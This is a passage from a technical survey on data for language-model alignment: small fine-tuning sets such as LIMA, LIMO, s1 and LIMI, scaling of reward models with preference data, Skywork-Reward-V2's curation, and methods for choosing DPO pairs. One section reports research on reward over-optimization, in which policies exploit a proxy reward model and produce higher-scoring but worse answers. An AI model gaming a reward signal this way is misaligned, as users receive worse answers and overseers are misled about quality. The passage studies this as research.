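Raghavendra and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. GPT-4o, judging the answers with the prompt from the LIMA paper, preferred the LIMA version's answer 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version's less than 1% of the time. A preference test can thus miss a threefold difference in accuracy when the less accurate model writes more like a chatbot, although the judge did prefer the more accurate model on the multi-step questions.

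For instruction following, the team used Conifer, whose prompts contain detailed constraints like those in the benchmark, and Dolly, whose prompts are simpler and less similar to it. According to the fitted curves, 100 Conifer examples improved Llama-3-8B as much as about 3,800 Dolly examples. Matching 1,000 Conifer examples would take more than 200,000 from Dolly, although this extrapolates far beyond the 15,000 that the team had. The ratio grows with the size of the dataset because Conifer's curve is steeper, whereas with random label errors, one accurate label is always worth the same number of noisy ones. However, Conifer's advantage is its closer match to the benchmark, and a different benchmark could favour Dolly.

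Another part of the hypothesis is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 100 news events more recent than its pretraining data. Its accuracy rose from 8% to 65% on direct questions about the events, but reached only 37% on questions that needed a further step of reasoning. A version first fine-tuned on multi-step questions reached 81% on the direct questions and 55% on those that needed the further step. Fine-tuning can therefore add facts, and earlier fine-tuning can make it easier for the model to use them.

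Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides disagreed partly because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". They propose measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when given the model's weights θ

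The program can contain compressed training examples, a small set of extra weights or a prompt. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model needs only a short program to do well on many tasks that would require a very long one without pretraining. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the team built many programs and recorded the score and length of each, which gives an upper limit on the shortest length needed for that score.

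On GSM8K, the pretrained models began with accuracies between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest model, Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, reached its best score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. A little information can therefore produce most of the improvement, while the last few points take far more. No one can test the claim that a small dataset is enough without first choosing a target score.

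### Small sets for reasoning

In early 2025, two groups tried to teach models long mathematical reasoning with about as many examples as LIMA used. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. Their main test was AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a 2024 competition for strong high-school students.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 817 problems with detailed solutions, which raised its accuracy on AIME24 from 16.5% to 57.1%. The same base model reached 50.2% after training on the 114,000 examples in OpenThoughts. Its accuracy fell to 6.5% after training on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, which shows that a large dataset can do harm. But the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of size, because the three sets also differ in their problems and solutions. OpenThoughts, for instance, includes coding and puzzles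 as well as mathematics.

Two smaller experiments isolate the causes better. In the first, Ye and colleagues kept 500 problems fixed and changed only the solutions. The best solutions, which explained each step and included checks of the work, led to AIME24 scores about 15 percentage points higher than the worst did. The second used three sets of 500 problems that differed in difficulty, all with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Harder problems raised the score by 16%, to 51.5%. The hardest set was drawn at random from past AIME exams, yet its score came within six points of that of LIMO's elaborately selected set. Most of the improvement seems to have required only hard problems and a strong model to solve them.

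*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Gemini model. Accuracy on AIME24 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made the model continue thinking after it tried to stop. The two papers' scores for the base model differ by ten points, so small differences between their final scores mean little.

The s1 examples were useful even though a grader found only 53.6% of their answers correct. The team kept the wrong answers because they wanted the model to imitate the process of reasoning. The choice of questions did matter. A model trained on 1,000 questions drawn at random scored 36.7%, compared with 50.0% for one trained on the chosen 1,000.

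The s1 project also trained a model on all 59,000 of its examples. That model scored 53.3%, solving one more of the 30 problems than the model trained on 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the test can't show whether the other 58,000 examples helped. Bespoke-32B, trained on 17,000 examples, scored higher at 63.3%, and a model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 reached 72.6%. DeepSeek-R1 supplied the reasoning for both, so a better teacher may explain part of the difference. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could achieve the same.

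Both methods depend heavily on the base model. When Ye and colleagues trained the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the LIMO examples, it reached only 10.0% on AIME24, although it has the same size and architecture as the newer model. They attribute the difference to better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on LIMO's data and got between 2.5% and 13.3%, depending on how the experimenters altered the prompts. A small set can therefore fail because the model is too weak to use it. *Input-Time Scaling* also concludes that the advantage of high-quality datasets shrinks as models become more capable.

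### Seventy-eight examples for an agent

In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. They fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a large open model, on 78 examples. Its score on AgencyBench, a test of such tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. According to the paper, the new score was 53.7% higher than that of models trained on 10,000 other examples.

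The count of 78 understates the dataset's size, because each example records an entire working session. In one illustrative task, the user asks for a board game in five stages, beginning with a clickable board and ending with a computer opponent that searches several moves ahead. The sessions average 42,400 tokens, the word fragments that models read. Together, the 78 examples hold about 3.3 million tokens, more than four times the roughly 750,000 in LIMA's 1,000 examples.

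The examples and the test also both concentrate on software development and research tasks. The result is therefore better evidence that a few long sessions can teach an agent this kind of work than that they can teach it to act independently in general.

### Reinforcement learning on very few problems

With a verifiable reward, a model can attempt the same problem many times and get a grade for each attempt, so a small number of problems can produce a large amount of feedback.

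*LIMR* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on 1,389 mathematics problems chosen from a pool of 8,523. It selected the problems on which the model's reward changed during training in a pattern that best matched its overall progress. On several benchmarks, training on these problems worked as well as training on the full pool, or better. In its account of this work, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that small sets of demonstrations worked best with larger models, while reinforcement learning on selected problems also improved smaller ones. This may be because a small model can't easily imitate a much stronger model's reasoning but can still learn from its own successful attempts.

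In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, which it attempted repeatedly. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, about the same as after training on 1,209 problems. However, all but 8.6 points of that gain came from learning to present answers in the right format, which fits the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis well. Related Qwen models can improve even with random rewards, so a large gain from one problem doesn't necessarily mean that the problem taught the model much.

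### The work behind a small set

The final number of examples leaves out the work that went into finding them and writing their answers.

| Dataset | Final size | Where the prompts came from | Where the answers came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,000 | Mostly high-scoring or moderated pages on community websites | The sites' users and the researchers |
| LIMO | 817 | Tens of millions of mathematics problems | Official solutions, human experts and several reasoning models |
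| s1 | 1,000 | 59,029 questions from 16 sources | A Gemini reasoning model |
| LIMI | 78 | 60 tasks from professionals, and 18 of several thousand that GPT-5 had written | Recorded sessions of people working with an AI agent |
| LIMR | 1,389 | 8,523 mathematics problems | The model's own attempts |

LIMA relied on a large amount of unpaid human feedback. Each of its 400 Stack Exchange answers had a score of at least 10, so together they had at least 4,000 more upvotes than downvotes. Users had also voted on the questions and on all the answers that the team did not choose. These votes are effectively preference labels. The dataset is small partly because thousands of people had already done much of the selection.

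For s1, models did this work. The team had Gemini answer all 59,029 questions, then removed 4,913 because of technical errors and 2,535 because of formatting problems. Two Qwen models attempted the rest, and the team discarded any question that either could solve, which left 24,496. Claude sorted questions by subject so that the final set would cover 50 fields. Choosing 1,000 examples reduced the training time from 394 hours on a single H100 processor to 7, which saves about $770 per training run at $2 an hour. It didn't reduce the cost of generating answers, because Gemini had already answered all 59,029 questions.

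Similarly, LIMR's selection requires a training run on the full pool to identify useful problems. The single problem in the one-example experiment also came from a ranking based on an earlier run with all 1,209 problems. A developer who trains only one model saves nothing by training on everything first. The method helps if the chosen problems also work for later models, or if someone finds a way to identify them without the first run.

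The program-length measure also leaves out this hidden work, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the final program but not the data and computing they used to find it. A prompt of a few hundred bytes may contain little information and still take a lot of both to find.

Anyone can reuse a published small set for almost nothing, so a developer who wants the same skill may never need the large pool it was selected from. A small set for a new skill is harder to build. In mathematics, s1 and LIMO could draw on decades of competition problems and on models that already reasoned well. In a field with no public archive of good answers and no stronger model to imitate, someone has to write the examples, as the LIMA researchers did for 200 of theirs.

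## Do reward models keep improving as preference data grows?

Meta's switch from demonstrations to comparisons for Llama 2 gave it more than 1.4 million pairs for training reward models. The value of so many pairs depends on how much each additional one improves a reward model. Early studies measured this with tens of thousands of pairs, and more recent ones have used millions.

### Anthropic's curve from 2022

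Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on conversations between crowd workers and Anthropic's early chatbots. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more helpful one. From about 96,000 such comparisons, the team fitted a formula for the share of unseen choices that a reward model predicts correctly:

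accuracy = 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. The logarithm is natural, since the paper elsewhere gives log(64) as about 4.2. Doubling D therefore adds 0.015 × 0.69, or about one percentage point of accuracy, and a tenfold increase adds about 3.5 points. Doubling the model's size adds half a point.

When each doubling of the data adds one point, further gains soon require very large datasets. According to the formula, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 72% with 80,000 comparisons and would need about 16.6 million to reach 80%.

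If all errors were random, cutting the flip rate from 0.3 to 0.1 would, by the same formula, help as much as quadrupling the number of labels, a gain of about two points on this curve. Because the curve is logarithmic, the gain is the same at any dataset size.

The 72% is hard to interpret because the test labels contain errors too. Anthropic's researchers labeled a sample of pairs themselves and agreed with the crowd workers only about 63% of the time. Random errors in the test labels pull measured accuracy toward 50%. If 20% of the labels were flipped at random, a measured 72% would mean a true accuracy of 87%, and a perfect reward model would score only 80%. Measured accuracy would then have to level off by 80%, however much preference data was added.

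The formula doesn't fit every kind of data. On a public set of comparisons between summaries, the learning curves changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, and Bai and colleagues did not find a simple formula for the curves.

Old comparisons also become less useful as the policy improves. The reward models were less accurate when both replies scored highly, partly because good replies are harder to tell apart and the dataset contained few of them. The team therefore updated its chatbots about once a week and collected 22,000 comparisons of their newer replies. Crowd workers clearly preferred the resulting assistant, and an experiment that held the dataset's size fixed supported this finding.

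### More data and over-optimization

Training can push a policy toward answers that the reward model overrates. Past some point, answers with higher scores tend to be worse, which researchers call over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this by using a reward model in place of human labelers. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, so they could compare any answer's proxy score with its gold score.

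The simplest way to use a proxy is best-of-n sampling, in which a policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The gold score then followed a simple curve:

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the selected answers depart from what the policy would normally write. It is about 1.2 for the best of 10 answers and 2.4 for the best of 1,000. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain rises until d equals α/(2β), then falls.

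One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy picked "A sponge" out of 10 answers. Out of 100, it picked one about a tornado full of sharp debris. The tornado answer had a higher proxy score than "A sponge" (0.90 versus 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 versus 0.48). The gold model also makes mistakes. When the proxy picked an answer about a pothole out of 30,000, the gold model scored it above "A sponge".

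With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, they all improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. More data also led to higher gold scores and less over-optimization.

The improvement came from new comparisons rather than from longer training. A reward model that guesses at random has an average penalty of 0.693 per pair. Training once on 2,000 comparisons reduced this to 0.686, and training four times on the same 2,000 reduced it only to 0.684. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

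Random error in the scores can't easily explain why the gold score eventually falls. Suppose that the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. For each extra point of proxy score, the gold score then rises on average by

variance of gold scores / (variance of gold scores + variance of noise)

This fraction is always positive, so noise of this kind makes selection less effective but never harmful. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops improving the answers.

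They did not find a clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, so the most it can do is identify the best of those. In the simplest case, where every answer is relevant to every prompt, this limits the policy's average gain in quality:

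gain ≤ σ × √(2 × log(1 + 2M))

Even if every label is correct, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations above an average answer with 1,000 comparisons and only 5.4 with a million. The gain also can't exceed σ × √(2K), where K is the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. A developer should therefore allow a larger KL divergence as the dataset grows, but only in proportion to the logarithm of its size.

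The model leaves out a reward model's main purpose, which is to predict the quality of answers that nobody has compared. The team therefore tested the formula with real reward models, using one with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels and recorded the best score each achieved on new prompts by choosing among up to 8,192 answers.

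For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this best score. Log M alone explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained only 57%. On the square-root curve, going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons would add about 30% as much to the score as going from 600 to 300,000 did. The pattern held when the team randomly reversed 33.6% of the labels, though the fit was looser.

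Both experiments define the labeling model's scores as the truth, so the labels can't contain a shared bias. The results therefore show what additional data can do when the labels measure what they are meant to measure.

### Fifteen million forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues used Stack Exchange votes instead of paid annotation. They drew two answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as better, counting the asker's acceptance as an extra vote. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one pass over the 15 million pairs.

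All three models improved on the tests with deliberately flawed answers. Their loss (the average penalty per pair) fell as a power law, so each doubling of the data reduced it by roughly the same proportion. The team suggests that some well-known weaknesses of reward models, such as giving high scores to polished but wrong answers, may come from too little training data.

The six tests with definite answers covered programming, mathematics, expert knowledge and following instructions. The smallest model improved on none of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two but got worse on harder tests, and only the largest improved on all six. A developer with a small model could easily have concluded that preference data had stopped helping.

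The tests of subjective preferences used choices made by members of the public, trained annotators and GPT-4. The loss on these tests soon leveled off or rose, regardless of the model's size.

Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to style. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of pairs where they preferred the shorter one. With more data, it kept improving on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred without getting worse on the others, so its judgments depended less on length. A model that stops rewarding length will score lower on a test whose labelers prefer long answers.

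Two tests that use AI judges support this explanation. Wang and colleagues used reward models from different stages of training to choose among 256 answers to each prompt. Arena-Hard's instructions to the judge ask for concise answers, and scores kept rising until the reward models had trained on about 10 million pairs. AlpacaEval's instructions ask only for the best answer from a human perspective, and the largest reward model's score peaked after 600,000 pairs.

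Style can't be the whole explanation. Adjusting for length and formatting made little difference on the trained annotators' labels, yet the loss also didn't fall there with more data. On the public's choices, the adjustment revealed an advantage for the 72-billion-parameter model over the 7-billion-parameter one, but no benefit from more data.

Noise in the test labels is another possible explanation. In one example from the public's choices, the voter preferred a false mathematical proof to a correct counterexample, and in another, the voter preferred a program that could not run. Errors like these can make the loss rise even if the reward model is improving, because the loss depends on the model's confidence as well as on which answer it prefers. Suppose 30% of the test labels are wrong and a model always scores the better answer higher. If the score difference is 1, the average loss is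 0.61. If the model becomes more confident and the difference grows to 3, the average loss rises to 0.95.

Noise is a weaker explanation for the trained annotators' labels, because they went through strict quality control. Votes on Stack Exchange may partly measure something different from what people want in a chatbot, in which case more votes would not help. Wang and colleagues also suspect this kind of conflict, and they argue that progress on subjective preferences depends more on better ways of annotating and modeling them than on more data.

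Training on the forum votes first still helped with smaller datasets. The team trained 72-billion-parameter reward models separately on HelpSteer2, which has about 7,000 pairs from trained annotators, and on a public collection of 800,000 pairs. With HelpSteer2, starting from the forum-trained model raised accuracy on mathematics from 69.9% to 77.2%, close to the 79.4% reached with the 800,000 pairs alone. Accuracy on the public's choices rose from 64.8% to 66.7%, compared with 68.1% for the larger set. The forum data added less when the team used it with the 800,000 pairs.

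### The same number of pairs from different forums

Before choosing Stack Exchange, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. Training on Stack Exchange data produced higher scores than training on Reddit or Quora data on all five benchmarks. They then removed pairs that a 72-billion-parameter reward model ranked differently from the voters. The last column of the table is a simple average of the five benchmark scores.

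| Training pairs | Public's choices | Questions with definite answers | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 62.3 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 62.8 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 71.7 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 71.6 |
| Quora, filtered | 62.2 | 62.9 | 72.2 |
| Stack Exchange, filtered | 63.5 | 64.1 | 72.5 |

The nine-point advantage of Stack Exchange doesn't seem to come from the subjects it covers, because pairs about mathematics alone worked as well as the full mixture. It also doesn't seem to depend on how decisive the votes were, because pairs whose answers differed by only one or two votes produced about the same results as pairs that differed by eleven or more. The team credits Stack Exchange's stricter moderation, which is plausible, but the forums also differ in their questions, answers and voters, so the comparison can't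 isolate the cause.

Filtering almost eliminated the difference between Quora and Stack Exchange. The filter may have removed many errors in Quora's votes, but models trained on the filtered data may also have learned the filter's own preferences. Models trained on the Stack Exchange pairs that the filter had rejected learned nearly the opposite preferences. On one benchmark they were right only about a quarter of the time, so reversing their choices would have made them about as accurate as models trained on the accepted pairs.

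Keeping only the pairs where voters agree with a reward model in effect replaces the voters' labels with the reward model's. For this reason, Wang and colleagues chose not to filter and treated contradictory votes as real differences in preference.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 curated 26 million pairs

The *Skywork-Reward-V2* project made the opposite choice, but it based its filters on human judgments. It gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and focused on deciding which labels to trust.

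The work began with an earlier Skywork dataset of 80,000 pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a short description of the task, including how objective and controversial it was, what a user would want from the answer, and how to judge it. Human annotators then checked the description and the label. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. They could consult other models but had to make the final decision themselves. The project calls the resulting labels "gold" and labels from AI annotators "silver".

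Next, the team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. For each mistake, the team searched a pool of unchecked data for up to eight similar pairs. For correct predictions, the team retrieved fewer pairs when the model was more confident. For instance, it retrieved four pairs if the model gave the gold label a probability of 0.6, and one if the probability was 0.95. New labels therefore went mostly to the kinds of pairs that the reward model predicted wrongly or with low confidence.

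Several language models labeled the retrieved pairs. The prompt for each pair included similar pairs with gold labels, so the models could follow the human annotators' reasoning. Each model judged each pair repeatedly, with the two answers in random order, and the team combined the votes within and across models. After eight rounds of training, searching and labeling, the project had about 1 million pairs.

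The remaining pairs, which originally had no human labels, went through automatic filters. A pair stayed in if the best reward model so far agreed with its existing label. Otherwise, the AI annotators decided, again with gold examples in the prompt. The team also trained a separate reward model on the human-checked labels alone. The team accepted about 5 million pairs without further labeling because both this model and either the AI annotators or the best reward model agreed with the original label. The final training set contained 26 million pairs.

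The team trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on this set, and it averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The previous best open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. An earlier Skywork model, built on the same Llama model as the new one but trained on only 80,000 pairs, averaged 69.1. Between the two Skywork models, the average rose about two points for each doubling of the data, although the training method also changed.

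The gain was even larger on a benchmark where the correct answers are known, from 62.5 to 83.4. The filters' stylistic preferences alone can't easily explain that. (How well such benchmarks predict the quality of a policy is a separate question.)

The choice of base model mattered too. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.3 after training on the same 26 million pairs, 6.5 points below the Llama version. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9, about the same as an earlier Skywork model that had 27 billion parameters but was trained on far less data. A larger curated dataset can partly make up for a smaller model.

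### What the curation added

Adding 12 million uncurated pairs from an early, 16-million-pair version of the data barely improved the project's reward model. With curation, the model improved most when the automatic filters added the most pairs.

Two differences may explain why uncurated pairs helped little in Skywork while unfiltered votes helped on many tests in WorldPM. First, language models labeled most of Skywork's uncurated pairs, and their errors are probably less independent than those of thousands of voters. Second, WorldPM began with models that had never seen a preference pair, while Skywork added its data to a seed set that was already good. In WorldPM too, forum data helped less when the team had plenty of other data.

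Reversing the labels of rejected pairs and adding the pairs back improved the Skywork model at every stage, and raised the final version's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. As with the rejected Stack Exchange pairs, a filter that can identify labels contradicting its predictions can also supply the opposite labels. Human annotators had checked the examples that Skywork's filters relied on, so the procedure extended a fairly small number of human judgments, and any bias in them, to millions of pairs.

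An 8-billion-parameter model had already passed the previous best open model after training on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the early dataset. That score came from partway through a training run on the full dataset. The first few hundred thousand curated pairs therefore provide much of the benefit. But producing those pairs required human checking and several rounds of AI labeling, so they cost more than 290,000 ordinary labels would have.

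Two smaller experiments compared ways of curating the data. Both used only the first of the eight rounds, because repeating the whole process for each variant would have taken too long. In one, the team added randomly chosen pairs to the seed data and varied who checked them. Checking by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, which may be chance. Human checking raised it by 2.3 points over the seed model. Giving the language models similar human-checked examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with language-model checking without those examples.

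The other experiment varied what the human annotators had to work with:

| Information available to annotators | Gain over the seed model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 points |
| Also the written description of the task and how to judge it | 1.1 points |
| Also search engines, other tools and the full protocol | 3.2 points |

The same annotators worked under all three conditions but labeled a different set of pairs in each, so that they could not remember their earlier decisions. Before the experiment, models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators could therefore come from a difference between the sets, but the 3.2-point gain is much too large to be explained that way.

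Human labels were thus much more valuable when annotators could check the answers. People who saw only the conversation added hardly more than language models did in the other experiment. The protocol also takes longer, so its value for a given budget depends on how many ordinary labels annotators could have produced in the same hours. The failure of the 12 million uncurated pairs suggests that, for this project, even very many ordinary labels would have been a poor substitute.

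### Reward models in 2026

Researchers still train new reward models on fairly small curated sets. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) used 130,000 pairs, drawn mainly from Skywork's older set of 80,000 and UltraFeedback. Researchers may choose small public sets as much for convenience as because they believe more data would not help, since these sets take less compute to train on and make results easier to compare.

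Larger preference datasets have not always produced better reward models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model trained on more than 2.4 million pairs, some labeled by people and some synthetic. The 20-billion-parameter version averaged 67.1 on the seven benchmarks in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, while the older Skywork model, with 8 billion parameters and 80,000 training pairs, averaged 69.1. The two had different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra pairs, but they did not guarantee a better reward model.

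*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) trained a reward model that writes out its criteria and reasons before choosing an answer. The training data came from four public collections covering conversation, mathematics and code. One is Skywork's set of 80,000 pairs, and another is HelpSteer3, in which professional annotators explained their judgments in writing. A third pairs each working program with a version containing a deliberately inserted bug, so the correct label is known in advance. Its creators also removed clues, such as comments about errors, that a reward model could have learned to look for instead of the bug.

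A large Qwen model then judged every pair, and the researchers discarded those where it disagreed with the existing label. This removes some mislabeled pairs, but also correctly labeled pairs that the Qwen model misjudged. The labels for the programs are almost certainly correct, so the discarded program pairs would mostly be those with bugs that the Qwen model had missed, which the new reward model could have learned to catch.

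## Which preference pairs are worth having?

A developer who wants to keep only part of a preference dataset has to decide what makes a pair useful. Most selection methods score each pair and keep a fraction of the pairs. They differ mainly in how they calculate the score.

One common score is the reward margin, which is a reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one. A large margin suggests that the label is correct, while a negative margin means that the reward model scored the rejected answer higher.

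Another score comes from the model's own confidence. After DPO, a policy can act as a reward model, because training has made some answers more probable and others less:

implicit score = log(probability after DPO / probability before DPO)

The implicit margin is the difference between the two answers' implicit scores.

The most direct measure of a pair's value is its influence, an estimate of how much training on the pair would reduce the loss on a separate, trusted set of pairs.

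### Selecting by margin

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, combine the two kinds of margin in a method called BeeS. They argue that training on pairs with large margins, where random errors are rare, counteracts the way such errors shrink the differences that a model learns between answers. The method has four steps:

1. Draw a small random sample of the pairs and train a small model on it with DPO.
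2. For every pair in the dataset, calculate the margin from a reward model and the implicit margin from the small model.
3. Convert each margin m into a probability that the label is correct, p = (m − L) / (U − L). Margins below the lower bound L count as L, and margins above the upper bound U count as U.
4. Combine the two probabilities, exclude pairs with negative margins, and keep those with the highest combined probability.

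The formula for combining them assumes that the two scores err independently:

combined probability = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

Suppose the bounds are −2 and 2. If both margins are 1, each gives a probability of 0.75, and together they give 0.9. If the second margin is −1, the combined probability falls to 0.5, and if it is −2, to zero.

On UltraFeedback, the implicit margin and the reward model's margin were only weakly correlated, and many pairs with a high implicit margin had a strongly negative margin from the reward model. Implicit margins from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters agreed closely, so a small model can score pairs for a larger one.

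Deng and colleagues used BeeS to select the top 10% of UltraFeedback, roughly 6,000 pairs. Training Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on these pairs raised AlpacaEval 2.0 scores by 3 to 8 points over training on the whole dataset. Deng and colleagues also applied BeeS to pairs that a policy generates during training, and keeping 25% of them gave an improvement of about 3%.

### The preferred answer matters most

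A large margin can come from a very good preferred answer or a very bad rejected one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the preferred answer has much more effect. If the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

new probability ∝ old probability × (share among preferred answers / share among rejected answers)^(1/β)

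Here β controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. Suppose a certain kind of bad answer makes up 0.1% of the preferred answers and 10% of the rejected ones, a ratio of 0.01. If its share of the rejected answers rises to 30%, the ratio falls to 0.003, but the policy would hardly ever have given that kind of answer even at 0.01. Making the rejected answers worse therefore adds little once the preferred answers are clearly better.

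Preferred answers have a larger effect because they determine where the new policy puts its probability. When β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the starting model, the formula reduces to the distribution of preferred answers. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferred answers limits what DPO can achieve. The limit isn't strict at the more usual β of 0.1, which gives an exponent of 10 and can concentrate the policy on the best preferred answers.

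The theory also implies that DPO can't raise the probability of a good answer that is missing from the data, but real models don't always behave this way. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025), one training step on a single pair also made an answer similar in meaning to the preferred one more probable. With many pairs, these side effects made many of the preferred answers less probable.

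To test the theory, Pan and colleagues started from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had already been through SFT. They collected five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and ranked them with a Skywork reward model. The table gives the trained models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length. The starting model's win rate was 12.7%.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
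|---|---|---|
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the preferred answer moved the win rate by 10.7 points, compared with 2.9 for changing the rejected answer. The preferred answer had the larger effect even though its average reward score varied less, over a range of 4.0 points compared with 5.3 for the rejected answer. Per point of reward score, its effect was about five times as large. Both effects were small on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

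Another experiment separated the effect of the preferred answer's quality from that of the margin. Better preferred answers raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the margin was held roughly constant, while a wider margin raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred answers were identical.

Selecting pairs with large margins may therefore work partly because it also selects good preferred answers. But the experiment doesn't rule out Deng and colleagues' explanation, because the same reward model had ranked all the answers, so there were few contradictory labels for a margin filter to remove.

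DPO becomes almost the same as supervised fine-tuning when the preferred answers are fixed, the policy keeps generating the rejected ones as it trains, and β is small. Under these conditions, DPO pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down with nearly equal force. But a policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so the downward pushes on its own typical answers cancel out on average, and the policy mostly learns to imitate the preferred answers. In the experiments, this form of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, and plain fine-tuning on the same preferred answers reached 35.8%. For pairs like these, paying for a better preferred answer is much like paying for a better demonstration.

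### A useful pair for one model may harm another

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, measured usefulness by influence. A gradient lists how the loss would change with a small increase in each of a model's parameters. The influence of a pair is approximately

(gradient of the loss on the trusted set) · (gradient of the loss on the pair)

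The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Training moves the parameters against the pair's gradient, so a positive total means the step should also reduce the loss on the trusted set.

Zhang and colleagues trained two small models on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, calculated each pair's influence on 3,000 others, and divided the 5,000 into thirds by influence. They then continued training the models on each third separately. The pairs with the lowest influence made the models worse at ranking 300 test pairs. Those with the highest influence helped at first, but the test loss later rose as the models overfitted. Only the middle third steadily improved the models. The researchers attribute this to errors and personal taste in the trusted labels, which make extreme influence scores unreliable, so they discard pairs at both ends of the range.

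Calculating influence for 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours on a model with 1 billion parameters. A faster method takes 5 minutes. It compares a pair's loss under the current model with its loss under a copy trained on the trusted set, and calculates the pair's implicit margin. It keeps pairs that fall in the middle range on both measures. On a model small enough for exact influence scores, the two methods gave similar results.

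Because both methods depend on the model, they choose different pairs for different models. The choices overlapped more within the Pythia family than between families, which fits the close agreement that Deng and colleagues found between two Llama models.

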